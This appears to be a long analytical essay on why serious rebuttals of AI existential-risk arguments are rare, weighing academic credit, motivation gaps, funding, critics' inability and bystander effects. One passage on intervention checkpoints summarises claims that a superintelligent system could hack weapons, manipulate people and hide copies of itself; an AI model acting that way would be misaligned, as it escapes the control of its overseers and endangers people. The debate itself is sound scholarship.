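*Motivating Contributions to Public Information Goods*, a 2018 working paper, describes a 2016 experiment that asked 3,974 academic economists by email whether they would spend 10 to 20 minutes commenting on Wikipedia articles in their field. The emails varied in two ways. All the economists read that a typical article had 426 views a month, but half also read that the articles they received would have at least 1,000. Separately, a third of the economists read nothing about any benefit to themselves. Another third read that the articles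 might cite their own research. The rest read this too, and also that a public Wikipedia page would acknowledge their help.

Of the economists who opened the most basic email, 45% agreed to help. The share rose to 51% among those who read that the articles might cite them and that many people would see their comments. But none of the offers significantly affected what the economists contributed. In all, 1,603 agreed to help, and 512, about 13% of those invited, commented on at least one article.

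Even the rise to 51% may have had little to do with credit. In the published version, Chen, Farzan and colleagues treat the mention of citations as a sign that the articles would match the economist's expertise. According to a press summary, the University of Michigan's *Motivating experts to contribute to open content* (2024), the offer of public recognition made no difference to how many agreed. The fit between the economist and the task mattered much more. Economists wrote longer and better comments when an article was close to their own research, and they were 21 percentage points more likely to agree if they worked in the same area as the people who invited them.

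This counts against the credit explanation, but only slightly. Being cited in a Wikipedia article earns an academic very little credit, so the experiment can't show how many experts would write a rebuttal if it counted as much as a paper in a leading journal. The low rate of follow-through is more relevant. Nearly half of the economists who read the basic email were willing to help for nothing, but about two-thirds of those who agreed never wrote a comment. A 200-hour rebuttal takes 600 times as long as a 20-minute task, so goodwill alone is unlikely to produce many rebuttals.

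### Philosophers get credit for disagreeing

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the empirical sciences, and philosophy works differently. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page article attacking the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and it made him famous. A good objection in philosophy rarely settles the question, because other philosophers keep discussing both the argument and the objection. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen responded to the fisheries study by pointing out that there are hundreds of rebuttals of Plato and Kant, and that nobody expects them to reduce citations of either philosopher.

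Much of the AI risk argument is philosophy, and a philosopher can criticise the orthogonality thesis, for instance, without a laboratory or data. The argument was also well known by 2014, and well-known work tends to attract critics. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that criticised papers in *PNAS* ranked, on average, at the journal's 68th percentile for citations, compared with the 50th expected if critics chose papers at random. In *Physical Review Letters* the average was only the 54th, so the tendency is not always strong.

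A small share of a very famous work's citations can still be a lot. Suppose researchers cite a book 1,000 times a year. A critique that did only as well as the average comment in the *American Economic Review*, which gets seven citations for every 74 of its target's, would receive about 95 a year. It would be among the most cited papers of most academics' careers. If credit were the main obstacle, philosophers should have been the first to answer Bostrom in detail, and young philosophers should have been especially keen. Yet Swoboda and colleagues, who acknowledge some exceptions to the lack of rigorous scholarly opposition, name only one, a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon.

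### Did the arguments appear in the wrong places?

One possible reply to this objection is that academics get credit for joining a discussion that other academics are already having, and until about 2023 the discussion of AI risk took place mostly in books, blog posts and private documents. As late as 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* described much of the thinking on the subject as informally written or non-technical. It also noted that computer science had no culture of evaluating the possible harms of new technologies in its publications. A machine learning researcher with a good rebuttal would have struggled to find a journal or conference that would publish it.

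The reply is convincing for computer scientists but weaker for philosophers. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, and Bostrom had already defended the orthogonality thesis in the academic journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012, so philosophers could have answered either in the usual way. After the philosopher David Chalmers published a long article about the prospect of superintelligent machines in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, the journal printed more than twenty commentaries on it. Not all of the commentators were critics, and few had room for a full rebuttal. But this gives the credit explanation some support, because many academics wrote about the subject once a journal had made space for them.

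If critics had only been waiting for academic papers to answer, they should have written more as the scholarly literature later grew. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) counted about 10 publications that mentioned global catastrophic or existential risk in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. AI was the largest topic. These totals include some publications that mention the risks only in passing.

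Critics were still a small minority of those who wrote about AI. In September 2024, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and papers mainly about something else, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers. Only a few argued that talk of losing control of AI was highly speculative or of little value. One of these was by David Thorstad, a philosopher who disputes the idea that AI could improve itself at an ever faster rate.

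This seems to count against the credit explanation, but the test came early. A philosopher who started an article when ChatGPT made the subject fashionable at the end of 2022 might easily have waited until 2025 for it to be published. Swoboda and colleagues reached their verdict in January 2025, which was also early. Neither Jehn and colleagues nor Bareis and colleagues count papers for and against the arguments by year, so their work can't show whether the share of critics has grown since 2023. Both also leave out most writing on blogs and forums, where much of the debate still takes place.

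Scholarly criticism is publishable now. The review by Bareis and colleagues, published in *AI and Ethics* in January 2026, is highly critical of the papers it covers. They complain that many authors assume machines will become conscious, and that almost none consider the chips, data centres and investment that powerful AI would need. The first complaint doesn't apply to the usual AI risk argument, which requires a system to plan well and have the wrong goals, but not to be conscious. The second is more relevant, because physical limits could slow self-improvement. But Bareis and colleagues mostly leave the details to Thorstad, so their article is not a careful rebuttal either.

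A bigger problem for the credit explanation is that people who argued for AI risk had just as little academic credit to gain. A blog post does nothing for an academic's chances of tenure, whichever side it takes, yet Yudkowsky and others wrote hundreds of thousands of words making the case for risk. Some believers could also make a living studying existential risk at places like the Future of Humanity Institute, where academic fashion mattered less. Garfinkel worked there too, so the institute was willing to employ a critic, but someone who thought the whole subject was a waste of time would have been unlikely to apply.

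## The view that people who doubt the risk have little reason to write

Yudkowsky and other early writers on AI risk believed that everyone's life was in danger, and that belief can keep a person writing for years without credit. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary lacks that motive. In *Motivation gaps* (2024), titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who doubts the risk arguments, used this difference to explain why so much criticism of effective altruism and AI safety is hostile or lazy.

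### Waiting for an atheist to knock

The essay begins with an imaginary man called Dave, who has never thought about whether God exists. Two polite Christians knock on his door with glossy brochures and well-prepared arguments. Dave is impressed but wants to hear the other side, so he waits for atheists to knock. Months later, none have come. He looks for them online and finds a forum full of bad jokes and complaints about parents. The forum's few real arguments are weak, and the preachers have an answer to every one. Dave decides that God is probably real.

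That conclusion might be true, but titotal, an atheist, thinks Dave has reasoned badly. Christians who believe that the unconverted may suffer forever have an obvious duty to knock on doors, while atheists have no such duty and most can think of a more pressing cause than spreading atheism. Dave could therefore have met the same polite Christians and rude atheists whether or not God existed.

Emily, a school leaver choosing a career, makes the same mistake about AI. She meets clever, committed people who fear an AI catastrophe, and then searches online for a debunking. The top result calls the danger bunk without argument and moves on to present-day harms. When she takes the best objections she can find to her new friends, they show her rebuttals by full-time professionals in the field. She concludes that the critics are misguided and goes into AI policy.

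People who believe in the risk can have a much stronger motive to write than people who doubt it. Someone who thinks a year of writing could lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion can expect to save about eight lives, since about eight billion people are alive, while someone who thinks the chance is already zero can expect to save none. Doubters may find the arguments irritating, but titotal expects most of them to worry more about climate change, pandemics or global poverty. Even those who object to a policy, such as a six-month pause in AI development, can criticize it without addressing the argument behind it.

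### Not wanting a rebuttal is different from free-riding

A free-rider wants a rebuttal to exist, whereas an unmotivated doubter hardly cares. Both stay silent, so an observer can't easily tell them apart, but they would react differently if they learned that nobody else would ever write one. The free-rider would start writing or, if that took too much effort, regret the lack of one and perhaps help pay someone to write it. The unmotivated doubter would do nothing and wouldn't mind, because their benefit from a rebuttal, b, is close to zero.

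Suppose the 200-hour rebuttal in the earlier example is worth only 6 minutes to each of the 1,000 experts, instead of 2 hours. Together they would gain 100 hours from 200 hours of work, so the group is right not to write it. A fund that asked each expert for 12 minutes' pay would also fail, even if everyone were sure the others would contribute.

The loss falls on readers like Emily. A good rebuttal might be worth far more than 200 hours of work to them together, and they could pay someone to write it, but each would prefer that another reader paid. Free-riding may therefore still partly explain the scarcity of rebuttals, but among the people who need them rather than the people able to write them.

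Garfinkel's remark that sceptical researchers "generally will not take the time" fits either explanation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are a more informative case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They warned readers that they had not tried to answer counterarguments point by point, because that would have made the paper several times longer.

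Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, then wrote a long response. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor decided not to answer it point by point either. They thought Alexander had mistaken what the disagreement was about, and that they would probably talk past him in turn. They preferred moderated conversations, and described cooperation as more productive than "Substack rebuttals and counter-rebuttals". The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, however, wrote in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it owed its readers "a more targeted response", and argued against six of the pair's claims.

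Narayanan and Kapoor had the energy to write, since they were turning their essay into a book, and nothing they wrote suggests that they were leaving a rebuttal to somebody else. They valued explaining their own view more than rebutting another. That fits a motivation gap better than free-riding, although the reason they gave was that it is hard to be understood, and they are only two people.

### Funding for the two sides

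The difference in motive also affects who gets paid. People who fear an AI catastrophe may donate to groups that work to prevent it, but few people would donate to a group that argued there was nothing to fear. According to titotal, AI safety had half a billion dollars of funding, dozens of organisations and hundreds of full-time staff in 2024, while almost no organisation was dedicated to scepticism about existential risk. titotal could think of only a tiny handful of people who made a living from such scepticism, and had earned nothing from writing numerous sceptical articles.

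Titotal's figure of half a billion is probably too high for a single year at that time. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* includes a rough tally of $189 million for 2024. But funding has since grown well past it. The amounts listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with a little double counting. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

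These totals exaggerate the imbalance in funding for argument, because much of the money pays for technical research and training rather than persuasion. Some of the money has even gone to critics. As examples, titotal mentions prizes for criticism and the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that published many papers disputing effective altruists' usual views. The figures also start in 2024, so they don't cover how uneven funding was between 2014 and 2020, when the lack of rebuttals was most striking.

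Large budgets give some doubters a reason to write. If the danger is imaginary, a rebuttal that took 200 hours to write and moved 1% of the 2026 money to malaria prevention would redirect about $18 million. That should tempt an altruistic doubter who thinks donors would listen. Lack of interest therefore explains the scarcity of rebuttals better in the early years than now, because the movement was smaller then and any mistakes it made mattered less to outsiders.

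The money spent on AI risk shows that the donors are worried, but like Emily's slick videos, it is poor evidence of whether the danger is real. People who sincerely feared a catastrophe would spend heavily to prevent it, whether they were right or wrong. Some opponents of AI regulation nonetheless treat the money as evidence against the risk arguments. Fortune (2025) reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture, had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of donors. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

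### What drives the critics who do write

If doubt alone gives people little reason to write, those who do write must usually have another motive, and titotal lists several. Some think the movement does harm. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, regards talk of extinction as an excuse to neglect discrimination, while some technology enthusiasts fear that safety campaigners will delay a utopia. Others criticise a political enemy, work for someone with money at stake, dislike a particular person, or enjoy making fun of strange beliefs. titotal admits to the last two, and says that debunking the claim that a superintelligent AI could work out general relativity from a blade of grass was "way more fun" than arguing about politics.

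These motives all affect the writing. Angry critics tend to sound hostile, political ones hide whatever helps the other side, and those who write to amuse don't need to be fair. titotal concludes that the tone and quality of each side's arguments, taken at face value, are weak evidence of which side is right. To correct for this, titotal suggests imagining how strong the sceptical case would be if it also had a hundred full-time advocates. titotal calls this a tough mental exercise, and it is hard to see how anyone could do it reliably. The point about motives is a good reason not to count weak criticism as evidence for the risk, but it doesn't show what arguments those hundred advocates would have found.

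Low interest also makes criticism less informed. In the discussion under the essay, Thorstad wrote that someone who sees little promise in an idea has no reason to spend years learning about it, which is why very good academics publish poorly informed criticisms. A commenter, Rebecca, doubted that a thoughtful opinion piece, or even an academic paper, required years of study. Thorstad replied that writing anything good about effective altruism had taken at least a year, in a research-only job with half of the research time free for the subject.

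Critics who write careful rebuttals can't count on being noticed. titotal compared the reception of a scathing magazine article by the philosopher Leif Wenar with that of Thorstad's peer-reviewed paper against the idea of runaway self-improvement. Effective altruists discussed Wenar's article at length and published several replies, including one by Alexander. Thorstad's paper got modest approval and a few comments. This difference gives critics who mainly want attention from effective altruists a reason to be rude.

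### Objections from the essay's readers

The most direct challenge came from a commenter called Larks, who thought good work on both sides came from people strongly dedicated to the truth. Larks did not believe that AI safety researchers would write nasty newspaper articles if they lost their salaries, or that Gebru would write more rigorously with more money. Another commenter, Jason, answered that motivation could be necessary without being sufficient. A careful person who doesn't care about a subject won't write anything about it, including a careless attack.

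David T, also in the discussion, added that people choose their research topics, and those who apply for money to study existential risk mostly already think it important. As a result, the careful people who study it full time are mostly believers. He also pointed out that careful rebuttals are scarce on both sides. Gebru has written rigorous papers as well as scornful posts, but her opponents quote the posts and nobody writes high-quality rebuttals of the papers. If that is right, believers in AI risk are no keener than anyone else to refute work they consider unimportant.

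Larks also objected that people love to criticise, especially when something threatens their sense of moral superiority. This is surely true, and it explains why dismissals are so common. But the pleasure of criticising comes early and is unlikely to last through 200 hours of reading and answering the other side's best replies.

Larks also argued that much of the early work on AI risk lost its authors money and social standing. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes a similar point about the heads of AI companies, who gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is a good objection to the view that salaries explain the whole difference between the two sides. It doesn't weaken titotal's main claim that belief in a grave danger is itself a motive. If that claim is right, we would expect some people to write at their own expense, and most of the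 funding came from people who already shared the writers' fears.

Linch, another commenter, asked whether criticism of effective altruism was unusually hostile, or whether most criticism of anything is hostile and lazy. Nobody in the discussion had data. If most criticism is like this, a motivation gap isn't needed to explain the tone of AI sceptics, though it might still explain why so few of them wrote at length.

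titotal sets limits on the idea too. The less motivated side isn't always right: the people who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer cared more than those who shrugged, and they were correct. A motivation gap can't explain why effective altruists settled on AI rather than some other threat to humanity, and it only partly explains why many AI researchers are afraid. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Few of them can have been professional advocates.

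### Companies with money at stake

Climate change does not fit a simple version of the theory, as titotal acknowledges. Under that version, believers should campaign and deniers should not bother, yet climate denial is energetic, popular and well funded, because climate policy threatens billions of dollars of fossil fuel revenue. In the discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used the same reasoning to doubt that critics of AI risk lacked motivation, since some people had an "immense financial incentive" to keep such fears out of politics. titotal thought the fears had not yet hurt technology companies, but that big companies might start to fund debunkers if regulations "with teeth" came through.

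Company money arrived about 16 months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and investors, launched in August 2025. Such funds aim to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). A rival network, Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, supports tighter rules. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primary elections, including $21.3 million for or against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores. At $200 an hour, that $21.3 million would have paid for more than 500 careful rebuttals of 200 hours each.

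Opponents of AI regulation have also been active online. After an Anthropic employee's public resignation in September 2026 raised widespread concern about AI, Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted those of the most active critics into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Accounts with ties to the industry or the White House promoted much of this, though some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties. None of these examples addresses whether a capable AI system would seek power. However, Twitter is a poor place to look for careful rebuttals, so companies may have paid for some elsewhere.

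The discussion under titotal's essay suggests why a company might not want a careful rebuttal. Greenblatt thought one could draw attention to fears the company would rather people ignored, and Jason thought ridicule would reach far more voters. Olson's argument implied that a company with enough at stake might supply a rebuttal for everyone, but a company that only wants to avoid regulation can spend its money on election advertising instead. It may also be that nobody had a convincing rebuttal to offer.

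## The view that critics cannot rebut the arguments

Critics may have failed to rebut the AI risk arguments because they couldn't find anything wrong with them. The best argument for this explanation is that critics have had since the 2000s to find a flaw. Plenty of able people have wanted to see the arguments refuted, including academics who would rather see money spent on present-day harms and technology enthusiasts who fear regulation. A convincing rebuttal would have helped any of them, yet they mostly published ridicule or short objections with well-known answers.

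This strong form of the explanation is a reconstruction, because the writers who come closest to it claim less. Nielsen looked for a sceptical work as deep as the best books about the danger and was surprised not to find one. He thought the rebuttal was too often "mere proof by ridicule". But he added that "the sky is not falling" isn't an obvious subject for a serious book, which is closer to the motivation explanation.

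MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of Bostrom's book, did not address the argument that made people take the book seriously. Etzioni had complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers, and had responded with a survey of his own.

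The explanation that able people weren't interested fits Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's leading AI researchers, less well. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He then took part in many debates, often against his friend Yann LeCun, another leading researcher. A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024), he was still worried and answered a long list of objections. He had already taken a public stand, which can make a person harder to persuade. Still, he is the sort of person who should have found any obvious flaw in the arguments.

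### What Karnofsky made of the experts' silence

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, first heard the arguments in 2007. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that the lack of rebuttals led him to guess that experts had strong reasons not to worry and were "simply not bothering to engage". He thought one reason might be that advanced AI could be a tool, like a route planner, which works out an answer and leaves people to act on it, rather than an agent, like a self-driving car, which acts by itself.

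In 2012 Karnofsky published a long criticism of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Over the next three years he stopped believing that the experts had a good answer they weren't sharing. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons in full.

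Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence*. Instead the book got a lot of praise, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling. By early 2015, after reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, he considered his guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments "falsified". This change of mind was a major reason Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety.

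But Karnofsky's evidence shows only that experts had no answer ready, not that they had looked for one and failed. He had the impression that many of the book's points were new to them. Researchers who didn't care about the subject, or who thought discussing it would embarrass them, fit the motivation and academic credit explanations at least as well. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field covered the subject, so nobody clearly counted as an expert on it.

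He again treated silence as evidence when he saw no AI researcher use his tool argument against Bostrom and took this as a sign that it might not matter much. But if researchers weren't thinking about the subject, their failure to use the argument is weak evidence against it. A better reason for his doubt was that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools.

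Karnofsky came to favour taking simple arguments with surprising conclusions seriously "until and unless flaws are uncovered". This rule is sensible when people are looking for flaws, but a bad argument can survive for years if hardly anyone is checking it.

### Three kinds of inability

If critics did try to rebut the arguments and failed, this would mean that the danger is real only if they failed because the arguments are sound. They could also have failed because nobody yet knows enough to show where the arguments go wrong, or because the arguments have no fixed wording or test.

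If the argument is sound, able people who work through it should tend to be convinced. Karnofsky, for example, published a long criticism and later gave up much of it. But Garfinkel became much less worried after working through the arguments, and Christiano's 2018 post persuaded many people that AI abilities wouldn't jump suddenly. So critics have cast doubt on at least one step of the classic version. A believer can fairly reply that Garfinkel and Christiano still supported work on AI safety, so the problems they found didn't refute the whole case.

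The argument could also be wrong in a way nobody can yet demonstrate, as Zeno's paradox was for more than two thousand years. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, called the book's thesis "unproven" because it depends on three open questions. While such questions stay open, believers can't complete the argument and critics can't refute it. That may justify caution, since nobody can rule the danger out, but it isn't evidence that the danger is likely.

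Nielsen compares the problem to the foundations of quantum mechanics, where extremely able people have struggled to make progress. He gives three reasons why AI risk is so hard to argue about:

- The most convincing case for the danger would be a detailed recipe for causing extinction, but publishing one would make extinction more likely. Responsible people therefore stay vague, and critics dismiss what they write as vague.
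- A strong enough warning may lead people to prevent the disaster it describes.
- If a human can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, then finding that route doesn't take superhuman intelligence.

Nielsen thinks these difficulties would exist whether the fear was well founded or "total baloney". They also make a critic's work harder, because a critic can't identify the faulty step in a scenario that nobody has fully described. The lack of a detailed scenario would normally count against a supposed danger, such as a meteor strike, but here believers have a good reason not to provide one.

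The lack of a fixed wording also means that a critic can refute one version and leave the others untouched. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) describes many separate arguments for the same conclusion, and counts their number as weak evidence against their quality. Weak arguments are easy to make up, and one strong argument would be enough. If refuting one version takes 200 hours, refuting five takes 1,000, and a believer can still move to a sixth. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there was "no standard argument to respond to".

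Garfinkel ran into this problem after his interview. One long reply did appear, a two-part, 80-minute video for an online reading group, in which a defender objected that several of the arguments Garfinkel had criticised weren't in *Superintelligence* or in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate. Another defender held that the classic arguments weren't wrong, and that people had only applied them too literally.

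None of this proves bad faith. Garfinkel was summarising a large body of writing during a conversation, and people ought to improve their arguments in response to criticism. But if an argument survives because its defenders keep restating it, its survival is much weaker evidence that it's sound.

### How good are the popular objections?

The best evidence that the usual replies are weak is an analysis by Swoboda and colleagues, published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025. Because they found so little scholarly opposition to assess, they took three objections from newspapers, interviews and blogs, rewrote each as premises leading to a conclusion, and checked whether the premises were true.

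Swoboda and colleagues judged the Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, to be largely unsupported. They accept that such talk could cause some distraction. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains that better than fear of extinction does. Technology executives have a loud voice in policy, but so did executives in industries such as tobacco, who usually played down the dangers of their products. Politicians have not ignored present harms either. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks.

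The Argument from Human Frailty is that AI can endanger humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice, and that because we already have good reasons to guard against those, there is little need to spend much on studying how an AI might take over. Swoboda and colleagues agreed that reducing human failings would prevent many serious harms, but they rejected the conclusion because people may first have to study how a takeover could happen to know which failings matter most.

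They also doubted that every AI disaster would require a human failing. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their results. If that counted as a failing, so would every accident with any technology, and we would learn nothing useful about AI from the argument. Even if human failings are the cause, people may not be able to correct them well enough.

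The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument holds that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous system. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version, which was not to build one. Others have argued that a superintelligent system would still depend on people for electricity and chips, or that somebody would notice the danger and switch the system off. Swoboda and colleagues found it more promising to intervene before anyone builds such a system than afterwards. But developers might not recognise a dangerous system in time, and they would all have to agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

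Swoboda and colleagues had little hope for the later checkpoints, because a superintelligent system could hack into weapons, manipulate people and hide copies of itself. This is a good answer to Pinker and others who grant, for the sake of argument, that such a system might exist. But it relies on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds ours in almost every domain. Garfinkel's main objection was that no single system was likely to get so far ahead of the others, and the discussion of checkpoints does not address that objection.

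Swoboda and colleagues chose these objections because they were popular, and acknowledged that there were others. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, but a reader can check each step of the analysis without trusting the authors. The analysis shows that a person who relied on the popular press would have encountered poor objections, but it does not show that critics have nothing better.

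Surveys that cover more objections are less helpful. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", so they had decided that the objections were mistaken before sorting them. They answered the objection that superintelligence was hundreds of years away by saying that safety research might take even longer. Rapid progress in AI has since made that objection much harder to defend.

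Other replies change the question. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could kill everyone, which would give people a chance to learn. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answered that this was "not necessarily true" and that it was prudent to prepare for the worst. Preparing for the worst may be prudent, but that is no reason to think Shah's prediction is wrong. To the objection that the disaster depends on a long series of conditions, they answered that AI is already harmful and grows more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated, but this doesn't show that all the conditions will be met.

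PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* reduces the same survey to six objections and gives each a reply of a few sentences, about as short as the dismissals that believers complain about. The group, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, concludes that the sceptics' arguments "generally exhibit flawed reasoning".

The inability explanation holds only if the *best* objections fail, and newspapers and campaign groups are poor places to look for those. In 2022 Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, set out the basic case for AI risk step by step, starting with the claim that superhuman systems would probably pursue goals of their own, and listed the holes she saw in it. Nielsen, who had complained about the lack of deep sceptical work, recommended her list as one of three stimulating shorter pieces. If a good objection exists on a specialist blog while newspapers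 print bad ones, then critics were able to write one, but too few people read it.

### Believers left criticism unanswered too

Believers have also left careful criticism unanswered. Garfinkel reported in 2020 that he had seen no detailed rebuttals of Hanson's and Christiano's criticisms, and that nobody had written up some of the key arguments for the risk. He presumably wanted something more thorough than Yudkowsky's 2008 exchange with Hanson.

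The strongest reply to the inability explanation is that anyone who treats the critics' silence as a sign that the risk arguments are sound should also treat the believers' silence as a sign that Hanson and Christiano were right. But the classic risk arguments relied on a sudden leap in AI abilities, which Hanson and Christiano argued was unlikely. The two sides can't both be right about that, so silence must be misleading about at least one of them.

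Believers have replied to their critics. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) responds one by one to 22 criticisms by the writer Maciej Cegłowski. Half were about the argument itself and half about how it looked from outside, such as the complaint that believers seemed like cranks. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, keeps a list of replies to named critics, including his own to LeCun, the physicist Lawrence Krauss and the AI researcher Jeff Hawkins. Russell responded to the doubters in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*. Yudkowsky and Soares published extensive answers to objections online alongside their book.

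Many of these replies answered fairly short objections from famous people. Krauss's, for example, was about how much electrical power an AI would need. Replying to an objection like that takes less work than answering Hanson thoroughly, and more people are likely to read the reply. Believers seem to have chosen what to answer much as critics did when they wrote columns about paperclips and ignored the rest of *Superintelligence*.

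The neglect is more surprising among believers, because some were paid to study the subject and all thought lives depended on it. Lack of motivation can't easily explain why they left Hanson and Christiano unanswered. More likely, careful replies are scarce almost everywhere, as formal critiques are in scientific journals. But this rests largely on one reader's impression in 2020, and believers still answered critics more often than critics answered them. Critics' inability to rebut the arguments is therefore a weaker explanation than it first looks, but it could still be part of the answer.

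The exchange after Garfinkel's interview shows how easily a debate can stop even when both sides want it to continue. Howie Lempel, the interviewer, responded to the 80-minute video by pointing out that Garfinkel had put some of his arguments in writing, in four documents. The video's maker had seen them and dismissed them early on, but now promised to read them carefully. Lempel wrote that he would really like to watch the video but probably wouldn't have time. In his own question session, Garfinkel answered several comments and then stopped, also for lack of time.

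## Do larger groups leave more work undone?

If experts leave rebuttals to one another, a field with thousands of capable people could be no more likely to produce one than a field with ten. Psychologists began to study this behavior after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, when newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had done nothing. Kopányi-Peuker notes that later research found no evidence of so many passive witnesses, but the story led to the experiment that introduced the term "diffusion of responsibility".

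### One bystander or five

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One of the other speakers, who was actually a recording, then seemed to have a serious seizure. Some students believed they were the only listener, and others believed one or four more people were listening. They couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. By the time the recording cut out, about two minutes later, 85% of those who thought they were alone had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four.

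The victim needs only one listener to help. If each of five listeners helps 31% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that none of them helps is 0.69^5, or about 16%, so at least one helps about 84% of the time. For two listeners at 62% each, the figure is 86%. The victim's chance of getting help was therefore almost the same in all three cases, although each person in the largest group was much less likely to act.

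A group of five would be slower to send help, though. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a lone listener had about a 50% chance of having gone for help, while a group of five would not yet have sent anyone. The sample was also small, with only 13 students who thought that four others were listening. Four of the 13 helped in time, and if two of those four had stayed in their rooms, the 84% would have been 57%.

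In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues looked outside the laboratory, at security-camera footage of 219 street arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, and on average about four of the 16 people present did. With each additional bystander, the odds that somebody would help were about 10% higher. The footage can't show whether the same people would have been more willing to help if they had been alone, and Philpot and colleagues counted acts as small as a calming gesture as stepping in.

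People may also hesitate less when the need is obvious. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* describes an earlier review of many experiments, which found that the presence of others did not discourage people from helping in dangerous emergencies and could even encourage them. This is less reassuring when the help needed is a rebuttal, because an expert who thinks the AI risk arguments are silly doesn't see an emergency.

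### When a group does worse than one person

Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, used 80 bystander studies to compare the chance that a lone person helps with the chance that someone in a group does. Help was more likely from the group in 48 studies and from the lone person in 32. The lone person tended to do better only where at least about 80% of people would help by themselves. A group can hardly improve on that rate, and its members may wait for one another. Where few people would help alone, a group is more likely to include one of them.

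Rebuttals surely belong with the second kind of case. Suppose that 5% of experts would write one if nobody else could, and that they value the rebuttal at twice the effort of writing it. A single expert chosen at random would leave it unwritten 95% of the time. In Campos-Mercade's model, the chance that nobody writes falls to 60% with ten experts and about 50% with a hundred. It levels off because the willing experts in a large field start to wait for each other. If all the willing experts wrote, the chance that nobody writes would be under 1% with a hundred experts. So free-riding can make a rebuttal much less likely in a large field, even though the large field does better than a single expert.

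Campos-Mercade tested the waiting part of this model by letting people pay €3 to give €5 to somebody who had nothing. People who had paid when they were the only possible donor were less likely to pay in a group if they knew that most of the others were also willing to pay.

### Playing the volunteer's dilemma for money

Goeree and other economists have also tested the game directly by having people play it 20 times in groups of 2 to 12. As the theory predicts, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, while the theory predicts that they would be slightly more likely to.

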